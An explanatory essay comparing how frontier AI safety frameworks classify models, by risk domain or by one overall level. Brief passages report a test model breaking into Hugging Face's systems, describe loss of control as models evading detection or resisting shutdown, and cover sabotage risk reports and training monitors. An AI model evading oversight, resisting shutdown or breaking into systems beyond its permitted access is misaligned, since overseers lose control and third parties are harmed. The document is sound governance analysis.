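# Classifying frontier AI models by risk domain or by overall level

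## What safety frameworks classify, and why

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, and what protections it will apply when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They address catastrophic harms, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

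Most safety frameworks classify models by how dangerous they are. A developer can give the whole model one grade, called its overall level, or use domain-by-domain classification, which gives a separate finding for each risk domain (each kind of severe harm the developer assesses) without combining the findings. The choice affects which protections a model gets and how much outsiders can learn from the published result.

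At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, promising to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Many companies now have a framework because of that promise. Four more companies have since joined the commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research non-profit that first proposed such policies, lists twelve published frameworks.

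### From threat model to safeguard

A classification rests on a chain of reasoning, which is easiest to follow in biology.

Developers start with a threat model, a plausible pathway by which an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, someone with an undergraduate science education and almost no laboratory experience might try to make a known pathogen, relying on an AI model for the troubleshooting advice that an experienced colleague would otherwise have to give. The developer works out what a model would have to be able to do for this to succeed, and writes it down in advance as a capability threshold, an ability that calls for stronger protection once a model has it. Google DeepMind looks for the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to open a given path to severe harm. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quoted it in December 2025, if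 it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats.

Counterfactual assistance is more often called uplift: how much a model improves a person's chance of causing harm, compared with the tools they already had. In its simplest form,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline tools).

Suppose that one novice in a hundred would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and three in a hundred would succeed with the model as well. The uplift is two percentage points, but it could also be reported as a threefold increase. It also depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021, before chatbots were widely used. A developer that compared against last year's chatbots would find far less uplift from the same model.

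An evaluation tests how close a model is to the threshold. Nobody can ask novices to build a real weapon, so evaluations use proxies for the ability that the threshold describes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. A good score on any of these does not by itself show that the model could help someone build a weapon, so somebody has to weigh the results together and make a finding on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

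A finding that the model is over the threshold triggers safeguards. Some protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. Other safeguards govern deployment by limiting who may use the model and which requests it will answer. A defined set of these protections is called a safeguard standard. If the developer cannot put the safeguards in place, most frameworks commit it to stop deploying or developing the model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

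The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, compares capability thresholds with several alternatives in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds. Training compute is easy to measure, but a model's size doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. A risk threshold would cap the probability and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the most direct method but for now the least practical, because frontier AI has almost none of the failure data that aviation has collected over decades. With an outcome threshold, the developer identifies a disaster it considers intolerable and assesses whether the model would uniquely enable it. Capability thresholds became the usual compromise, since they are closer to the harm than compute and easier to measure than risk. METR found them in nine of the twelve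 frameworks. The Forum concedes that capability is an indirect proxy for risk and leaves out how people will use a system once it is released.

### Four meanings of "level"

A model's capability and the risk it poses don't always correspond, so people may mean different things by its "level". The word can refer to what the model can do, the risk it would pose without protections, the risk that remains with protections in place, or how strict those protections are. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) has separate names for close equivalents of all four: hazard, initial risk, residual risk and risk control measures.

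A worked example shows how they differ. Suppose that ten groups a year would try to use the invented model above, with its uplift of two percentage points, for an attack. Without safeguards, the initial risk is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 additional expected successes a year, or one additional attack every five years. If safeguards defeat 95 per cent of the attempts to get help, the residual risk is 0.01 a year, or one additional attack in a century, though the model's capability is unchanged. If a thief then copies the weights and runs them without the safeguards, the risk from that copy rises back toward the initial figure, while the developer's official safeguard standard stays the same. This calculation is simple only because its inputs are invented. The Frontier Model Forum calls risk estimation for real models complex and imprecise, because frontier models are many-sided, can be used for harm as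 well as benefit, and affect society accordingly.

The documents themselves mix measures of capability, risk and protection. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of model capabilities. Microsoft rates a capability's "risk level" as low, medium, high or critical, but it mostly describes these levels by how much the model helps people of different skill. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to proceed only where residual risk stays below their thresholds, but they may define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment context. Anthropic's AI Safety Level Standards, as the company defined them in 2024, grade the protections. Strictly, an "ASL-3 model" is therefore a model that runs under ASL-3 protections, and the label alone doesn't show how much risk remains.

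### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Anthropic took the idea of its AI Safety Levels from biosafety levels, the four grades of laboratory containment. At BSL-1, staff may work at an open bench and must wash their hands, while at BSL-4 they wear pressurised suits or work through sealed cabinets. The level describes the laboratory rather than the organism, though people often speak of "a BSL-4 virus". Virginia Tech writes in its guidance that the biosafety level is "not a designation, or synonym, for the organism(s) being used."

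The organism itself has a risk group, also numbered from 1 to 4, which reflects how severe the disease is and whether effective prevention or treatment exists. The containment required can vary with the procedure even when the risk group stays the same. For example, according to *Biosafety of rabies virus and related lyssaviruses*, a review of laboratory practice, authorities generally place rabies virus in risk group 3 because the disease is almost always fatal once neurological signs appear. Laboratory staff may handle properly inactivated samples at BSL-2, but they need BSL-3 to grow live virus or work with concentrated stocks.

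Earlier editions of the WHO biosafety manual described both risk groups and containment levels, and many readers concluded that an agent's risk group determined its containment level. WHO calls this a misconception in the foreword to the fourth edition, and bases that edition on assessing the actual work. It gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. WHO (2021) also noted that rapid COVID-19 tests were done outside laboratories, while growing the same virus required heightened controls.

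*An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) describes how automatically matching containment to risk group leads some laboratories to pay for containment their work does not need and others to under-protect their staff. This happens because a tuberculosis culture in a sealed tube and a concentrated pellet being broken up with ultrasound have the same risk group but very different chances of infection.

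When this scheme is applied to AI, the model's capability corresponds to the risk group, the safeguard standard to the biosafety level, and the manner of deployment to the laboratory procedure. The same model poses a different risk when a few vetted employees use it than when anyone can download the weights. The comparison is imperfect in two ways. Biologists can usually classify a pathogen from the record of the disease it causes, but a new AI model has no such record. A pathogen also mainly does one kind of harm, whereas a general-purpose model may be dangerous in biology, mediocre at hacking and useless for AI research, so a single risk group does not describe it well.

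### One model classified both ways

A hypothetical developer has tested a new model, Model A, in three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI research automation (AI speeding up the development of better AI). METR identifies these as the most common threat models among frameworks. The evidence is the same in both rows of the table, and only the classification method differs.

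| Method | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI research automation | Model A as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-by-domain classification | Over the threshold | Below, but close | Far below | No level |
| Overall level | No separate result | No separate result | No separate result | Level 3 |

The findings in the upper row make up the model's domain profile. The developer derived the lower row using the highest-domain rule, under which the worst finding in any domain sets the level for the whole model. Suppose a rival's Model B is over the threshold for cyberattack and far below the one for biology. Under the same rule, Model B is also Level 3, though it needs different safeguards and would worry different people.

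### Who uses the result

An executive deciding on a release has a deadline and needs to know whether any finding forbids the launch and, if so, what would lift the objection. An overall level gives a quick answer. Whether the developer classifies by risk domain or by overall level, it has to set the thresholds beforehand because, the Frontier Model Forum argues, decisions about safety measures are more ad hoc and trade-offs harder to weigh without them.

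The safeguard team needs to know the risk domain, because a filter that catches questions about growing pathogens does nothing against someone writing malware. Engineers can't build much from "Level 3" alone. They also need advance warning, because protections against the most severe harms can take a long time and a lot of money to prepare. For this team, the most useful entry in the table may well be "below, but close", which the overall level doesn't show.

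Regulators have to check a developer's result and compare it with other developers' results. The EU's Code calls for developers to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 is looser because it lets large developers set their own thresholds, with or without several tiers, as long as they publish how they define and assess them. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to work together on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Shared thresholds would be of little use if each company defined "high" differently.

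The public mostly wants to know whether a model is safe to have in the world and whether it is more dangerous than the last one. Whether it is safe is a question of residual risk, which neither row of the table shows because both start from what the model can do.

### Consistency, granularity and comparability

These needs pull in different directions, and three tests help in judging how well a method of classification meets them.

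Consistency means that the same evidence leads to the same classification, whoever assesses it and whenever they do so. It is measurable. If two reviewers classify the same set of models independently, Cohen's kappa gives their agreement after a correction for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e the share on which chance alone would have them agree. Suppose each reviewer puts half of forty models over a threshold, and they agree on thirty-four. Then p_o is 0.85, p_e is 0.5, and κ is 0.7. Cena-Diez sets 0.60 as the target for his own method of assigning biosafety levels, but the trial across several institutions that would measure it is still to come. A high kappa would not show that the reviewers are right, since they may share a mistake.

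Granularity is how finely a classification distinguishes between models. With three domains and three possible findings in each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible domain profiles, which the highest-domain rule reduces to three overall levels. The safeguard team needs the detail this removes, but the executive may not.

Two classifications are comparable if someone can draw a correct conclusion from putting them side by side, whether they come from two developers or from one developer in different years. Even when the labels match, the thresholds have to describe similar abilities, the uplift has to be measured from a similar baseline, and "level" has to carry the same one of its four meanings. Biosafety has only partly achieved this after decades. Countries agree on the principles behind risk groups but have no universal list, as *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis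 and research* points out in arguing that the bacterial genus *Orientia* belongs in a lower group.

Improving a classification scheme on one criterion can weaken it on another. Each added domain preserves more detail but requires another judgement on which reviewers can disagree. Detail can also make models harder to compare. If Model A is more dangerous in biology and Model B is more dangerous in cyberattack, their domain profiles don't show which is more dangerous overall. Assigning both the same overall level ranks them as equally dangerous, which may be wrong.

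## Choosing between one level for the model and a level for each domain

Anthropic began in 2023 by giving each model a single level. OpenAI scored each risk domain separately from the start but also gave an overall score, and Google DeepMind has never had an overall level. By 2026 all three companies set their thresholds domain by domain. But Anthropic and OpenAI have tied thresholds in different domains to the same few sets of protections, so their frameworks fall between the two methods.

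### Anthropic's first policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the large language models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave an attacker little more than a search engine would. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic left the definitions of ASL-4 and higher levels for later.

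The ASL-3 definition joined its criteria with "or", so a model's highest-risk domain set its overall level. Each model at that level needed the same package of security and deployment measures, so the package would have applied to both Model A, which is dangerous in biology, and Model B, which is dangerous in cyberattack.

General wording of this kind covers forms of catastrophic misuse that nobody thought to list. But testers can't run an experiment on "catastrophic misuse" until someone chooses a weapon, an attacker and a baseline. Two assessors who make different choices may reach different levels from the same evidence.

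In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several small departures from it. It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month limit. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain the tests could not establish the safety margin that version 1.0 called for, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, because nobody could yet confidently predict capabilities that far ahead. Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better way to track compliance. It is reasonable to infer that a single level per model was among the things Anthropic found too rigid, but Anthropic did not mention the number of levels in either conclusion.

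### Domain thresholds with shared safeguards

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024, moved the ASL label from models to protections. In version 2.2 (2025), each ASL Standard has one part for deployment and another for the security of the model weights. Each capability threshold belongs to a domain and determines which standards a model must meet after crossing it.

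| Threshold in version 2.2 | Deployment standard | Security standard | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | None |
| CBRN-4: substantial uplift for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | None stated |
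| AI R&D-4: full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | No upgrade stated | ASL-3 | Affirmative case |
| AI R&D-5: dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling | No upgrade stated | At least ASL-4 | Affirmative case expected |

An affirmative case is a written argument in which Anthropic has to identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and explain how it has reduced those risks to acceptable levels.

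Suppose that Model C has crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold and no others. It needs ASL-3 security, but its deployment protections can stay at ASL-2, so no single ASL describes it. Version 1.0 would have classified it as an ASL-3 model and required ASL-3 protections for both security and deployment. The numbers in the threshold names don't reliably indicate the required ASL either, since AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security.

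Anthropic first asks whether the model as a whole is notably more capable than the last model to go through full testing. A model qualifies if it shows a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. If neither condition holds, testing can stop there. Otherwise Anthropic compares the model with each threshold. If it can't show that the model is far enough below a threshold, it acts as though the model had crossed it, applies the ASL-3 safeguards that the threshold requires, and tests again to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4.

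Sharing a security standard between domains makes sense because a thief who copies the model's weights gets all of its abilities. The argument for sharing is weaker for deployment, where protections have to recognise particular kinds of request. Anthropic accounts for this by evaluating whether its ASL-3 deployment protections withstand persistent attempts to misuse "the capability in question". Two models could therefore both meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard with quite different filters.

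A shared standard also means that one edit affects every domain. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, the only insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. In May 2025, version 2.2 changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The thresholds stayed the same, but the protection required at every ASL-3 security threshold became somewhat narrower.

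Listing domains can also leave gaps. Version 2.2 has no threshold for cyberattack, so Model B would not trigger an automatic upgrade, although the general wording of version 1.0 would have covered it. Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities to investigate, and promised to test for them, consult experts and consider tiered access for models with advanced abilities. The company said it did this because neither the right threshold nor the right safeguards were clear yet. It also thought later evidence might show that a stricter standard was unnecessary, for example because defenders can use the same abilities.

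Anthropic justified the policy as a whole by saying that protections should be proportional to risk, so that the most dangerous models get the strictest safeguards and lower-risk systems keep more flexibility. Separate thresholds serve that aim better than a single level, since Model C does not need deployment protections meant for a biological threat. Version 2.1 refined the thresholds again by splitting the AI research threshold in two and adding CBRN-4. Anthropic said it wanted to clarify which abilities would require more than ASL-3.

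### Anthropic's third version

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic describes it as a comprehensive rewrite. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which list detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the models Anthropic has deployed.

The Risk Report assesses the company's deployed models together instead of one at a time. Suppose five deployed models each carry the residual risk calculated for the invented model in the last section, 0.01 additional attacks a year, and each attracts its own ten groups of would-be attackers. Together they add 0.05 attacks a year, or one every twenty years. Separate classifications would not show this total, but a report on all five models would.

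Anthropic's policy still covers individual models. In version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, the company refined how it updates the public between reports about the risks of a particular model. The policy also still has domain thresholds. Anthropic clarified the one for AI research in version 3.1 and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3. Its update notes last mention the ASL scale in May 2025. In its summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3, Anthropic neither retires the scale nor restates it, so it is unclear from them whether ASL-3 is still a formal standard. However, the company now explains changes to its policy without using the levels.

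One possible motive for the rewrite appears in a note from two weeks earlier. Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but added that ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on such judgements alone, the company had promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to report on the sabotage risk of every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it did so for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave this reason only for its sabotage reports. The connection with version 3.0, which introduced risk reports covering all deployed models, is an inference from the timing and the resemblance between the two kinds of report.

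Readers complained that some of the wording in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was unclear, and Anthropic responded with clarifications in version 3.1. One clarification was that the company can still pause development when the policy does not require it.

### OpenAI's four grades become two

OpenAI (2023) published the first Preparedness Framework as a beta on 18 December 2023. Under it, OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. It assigned these grades once before mitigation and once after. OpenAI could deploy a model only if all its grades after mitigation were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all high or lower. Later system cards, the reports that accompany new models, also gave an overall score, which was "medium" for o1.

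Grading models after mitigation made the labels hard to interpret. Suppose Model A scored high in biology, and OpenAI's filters brought the grade down to medium. A reader who saw only "medium" could not tell whether the model had little dangerous ability or was dangerous but well filtered.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the top two grades, High and Critical, and applies them to capability. A model is High if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI grades models separately for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework sets no overall level, and a model below High has no grade.

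OpenAI also began covering what a model can do and whether its protections are good enough in separate reports. A Capabilities Report, which replaced the earlier scorecard, covers the first, and a Safeguards Report covers the second. Model A therefore stays High in biology however good its filters are, and OpenAI has to argue separately that the filters reduce the risk enough. OpenAI explains in the change log that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. The companies' frameworks have converged at least in part because the companies read one another's. OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes that the pair of reports parallels Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing domains.

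Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses the same safeguard standards for more than one domain. All three High thresholds require the same High standard of security. High capability in biology or cybersecurity also requires protections against misuse before outside release. Only High capability in cybersecurity requires protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), and these apply to large-scale use inside the company.

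OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". Its announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the two remaining levels as thresholds that map to specific operational commitments. This does not directly explain why OpenAI also dropped the overall score, but the same logic would apply, because an overall score has no operational role once each category has its own safeguards.

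### Objections to the two-grade scale

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a critic concedes most of OpenAI's case for dropping the low and medium risk levels. The critic agrees that any model OpenAI would build is at least low risk in every category, that everybody had accepted the release of medium-risk models, and that every decent model was by then at least medium risk. The critic would still have kept the two levels because they were part of a scale from no danger to critical danger, on which people could place models and think about the distance between them.

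Four categories with four grades allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 domain profiles, not counting the second set of grades after mitigation, while three categories with three possible findings (below High, High or Critical) allow 27. Most of the lost detail is below High, where early warnings would appear. Model A's cyberattack result, which is close to the threshold but below it, is now formally the same as that of a model that can't hack anything.

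Two other provisions of version 2 weaken this objection, though OpenAI did not present them as a reply to it. The company says it will publish capability evaluations in every tracked category for major deployments, so outsiders can still look for a near miss in the test results. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, so the safeguard team gets its warning without a "medium" grade. Outsiders do lose the company's own short statement of where the model stands, and have to work that out from test scores.

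A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old one, with clearer thinking about how evaluations and mitigations fit together, but was "moderately worried about the thresholds". The main worry was the cybersecurity threshold, because no other category triggers safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI sets it too high, a model could be dangerous in other ways and still reach large-scale internal use without those safeguards. The critic also objected that OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work, which makes the framework a weak commitment.

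OpenAI did provide a partial backstop against a badly placed cybersecurity threshold. It studies long-range autonomy but does not yet track it, and one possible response it lists is to require a safeguards report on misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked category. Because any tracked category could trigger the report, this requirement would address the critic's worry about thresholds, but not the one about confidence in the safeguards.

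### A second OpenAI framework with three tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published another framework to show how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the company now has two published ways of classifying the same model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may address it better than testing before release. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the definition in OpenAI's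 *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

The two scales nearly match in cyber offence and CBRN, where Tier 2 repeats much of the wording for High and Tier 3 repeats much of the wording for Critical. They diverge on loss of control, where a model could reach High without reaching Tier 2, or the reverse. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that roughly equals an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection.

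With Tier 1, OpenAI again has a name for the region below High, a year after it removed its earlier names from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not say it had changed its mind, and the new tier more likely reflects the EU Code, which asks developers to define tiers. The tier also restores little of what the critic on LessWrong was sorry to lose. For cyber offence, it runs from help no better than public resources to material technical assistance with active operations, so Model A, which fell just short of High, would be in the same tier as a model with no hacking ability.

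### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no safeguard standard for Critical capability. Until it has one, OpenAI must halt further development of any model found to have Critical capability. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to two events. OpenAI had found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI said that most of the framework dated from December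 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. This explanation does not show whether OpenAI means to change the number of levels or bring back an overall one.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite yet, which would leave Version 2 as the latest text. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its items from 7 October to 9 November 2026, but those items don't cover the first seven weeks after the announcement.

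One measure that OpenAI announced at the same time depends on a model's overall capability rather than its level in each domain. The company now requires close monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. The monitoring samples every token, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what it could do. A trigger based on overall capability would have covered that model even if OpenAI had misjudged its hacking ability, provided that it was as capable overall as Sol. However, the rule also adds the cost of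 monitoring to training runs that may pose no danger.

### Google DeepMind's separate thresholds

Google DeepMind has classified models by domain since the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer adds no protections. The September 2025 version has levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, and takes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Most of these domains have a single level, but machine-learning research has two, one for greatly accelerating the work and one for automating it.

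This design doesn't combine the domain levels into a grade for the model, so Model A would be described only as having reached the level for CBRN. Google DeepMind does use one scale across domains for security. It recommends a security level for each critical capability level, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that ranks defences from 1 to 5 by how capable a thief they can stop. It recommends level 2 for CBRN, and level 3 or 4 for the two thresholds in machine-learning research. Any other developer can use RAND's scale too, which makes Google DeepMind's security recommendations easier to compare than a company's own "High" or "ASL-3".

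### Other developers

Microsoft's February 2025 framework resembles OpenAI's beta framework. Microsoft applies its four risk levels separately in three areas: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy.

Meta's framework, also from February 2025, uses outcome thresholds. Meta describes catastrophic scenarios for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, then rates a model by how much it would help bring them about. If the model would uniquely enable a scenario, the risk is critical and Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly but not enough to enable the scenario, the risk is high and Meta holds back release, while anything less is rated moderate.

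In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework that divides each domain into green, yellow and red zones. They set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for danger they consider intolerable. The laboratory then applied the framework to recent models and reported results separately in seven areas, including cyberattack, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The yellow zone covers models that come close to the red line without crossing it, which OpenAI's two grades leave out.

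xAI has no ladder of levels. In its framework of August 2025 the company set pass marks on tests. A model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about matters such as biological weapons, and should lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. These marks are easy to check, but they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on. A very capable model that refuses reliably would pass, and xAI's result would not show how dangerous that model would be if somebody stole its weights and removed the refusals.

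NVIDIA came closest to using an overall level. Its 2025 framework gives each model one risk score from 1 to 5, based on the model's capabilities, its intended use and how autonomously it acts. Two of those inputs concern how people use the model, so the same weights could get different scores in different products. The score is therefore closer to an assessment of a laboratory procedure than to a pathogen's risk group.

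The table describes the named version of each design. Only NVIDIA's framework and the two superseded designs, Anthropic's version 1.0 and OpenAI's beta, give the whole model a level.

| Framework | Unit of classification | Domains | Number of levels | Overall level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Whole model | Misuse and autonomy, in one definition | Three defined, more planned | Yes |
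| Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | Each domain, with a shared scale for protections | CBRN weapons and AI research; cyber on a watch list | Two thresholds per domain | No |
| Anthropic 3.3 (2026) | Each domain, plus risk across all deployed models | Include chemical and biological weapons, and AI research | No scale in the update notes | None in the update notes |
| OpenAI beta (2023) | Each domain, before and after mitigation | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy | Four | Yes, in system cards |
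| OpenAI version 2 (2025) | Each domain, with some shared protections | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Two | No |
| OpenAI legal framework (2026) | Each domain | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control; manipulation without tiers | Three | No |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Each domain | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, machine-learning research; loss of control exploratory | One or two per domain | No |
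| Microsoft (2025) | Each domain | CBRN, cyber operations, autonomy | Four | No |
| Meta (2025) | Each domain, through threat scenarios | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Three | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Each domain | Seven areas in its published tests | Three zones | No |
| xAI (2025) | Behaviour on chosen tests | Malicious use, loss of control | Pass marks only | No |
| NVIDIA (2025) | Whole model in its intended use | Capability, use and autonomy, in one score | Five | Yes |

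## Choosing the domains and writing their thresholds

A developer using a domain-by-domain framework assesses models only for dangers in the listed domains. Before testing any model, the developer therefore has to decide which kinds of harm to track and what a model must be able to do in each domain to count as dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes four features of the risks that belong in a safety framework: the model makes the harm easier to cause than existing tools do, the harm could be severe and widespread, a credible pathway leads to it, and it could happen immediately or be impossible to reverse. The Forum saw consensus emerging on three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third covers systems that pursue goals nobody programmed into them or that rapidly improve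 themselves. Every member company's framework covered at least two of the three domains.

OpenAI had published a similar list two months earlier. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Only measurability has no counterpart among the Forum's four features.

### Persuasion under the five criteria

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's beta framework. OpenAI dropped it in version 2 and did not even make it a research category, OpenAI's term for a capability it studies but does not yet test against thresholds. OpenAI explained its reasons in a single paragraph, without going through the criteria one at a time. Going through each criterion shows which parts of the decision are open to dispute.

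A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* reports that the beta version of the framework rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Such a model could presumably talk military officers or power-station staff into doing something catastrophic, so persuasion seems to meet this definition of plausible.

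A risk is measurable only if there are tests of a capability that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and whether persuasion qualifies is doubtful at best. An AI safety researcher quoted anonymously in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) thought persuasion was difficult to evaluate before deployment. Google DeepMind has tried to evaluate it with a new suite of tests involving human participants, described in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025). Experiments can measure how far a conversation shifts people's opinions, but such shifts are only distantly related to mass casualties. The same ability can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

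OpenAI's stated reason mostly concerns severity. It said the framework was for risks that meet its definition of severe harm (thousands of casualties or vast economic damage). A stolen election might cause neither, so this definition can leave out serious political harm. It can also leave out harm to individuals. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children or people who know little about AI, but such cases would count only if they added up to thousands.

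A harm is net new if the same people, using the tools of 2021, could not have caused it at the same scale and cost. Persuasion meets this criterion on scale and cost. Propaganda is old, but holding a separate, tailored conversation with each of ten million voters would once have taken an enormous staff.

The last criterion is that the harm is immediate or has no feasible remedy. Persuasion seems to fail this criterion, because people can correct a false belief and courts can order a new election. The critic considered this the only technical ground for excluding persuasion, but rejected it because a sufficiently persuasive model might persuade people not to stop it.

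Persuasion may therefore fail on measurability, severity or reversibility. None of these explains why it is missing from the research categories, which OpenAI reserves for capabilities that fall short of the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on usage rules and on investigating influence operations. Those measures are reasonable for ordinary political propaganda but inadequate for a model that meets the beta's Critical threshold, because such a model may already have done the harm by the time investigators notice it.

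Five months later Google DeepMind, using similar selection criteria, reached the opposite conclusion about the same capability. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in additional harm "at severe scale".

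### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Version 2 also split up the four CBRN threats, making nuclear and radiological capabilities a research category.

A nuclear explosion is plainly severe and irremediable, and a small group building a weapon without state support would be new. The case for plausibility is weaker, because the group would still need fissile material and specialised equipment, whatever a model told them. Nuclear capability most clearly fails the measurability criterion, because the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. By the Forum's four features alone, there would be a good case for including nuclear weapons.

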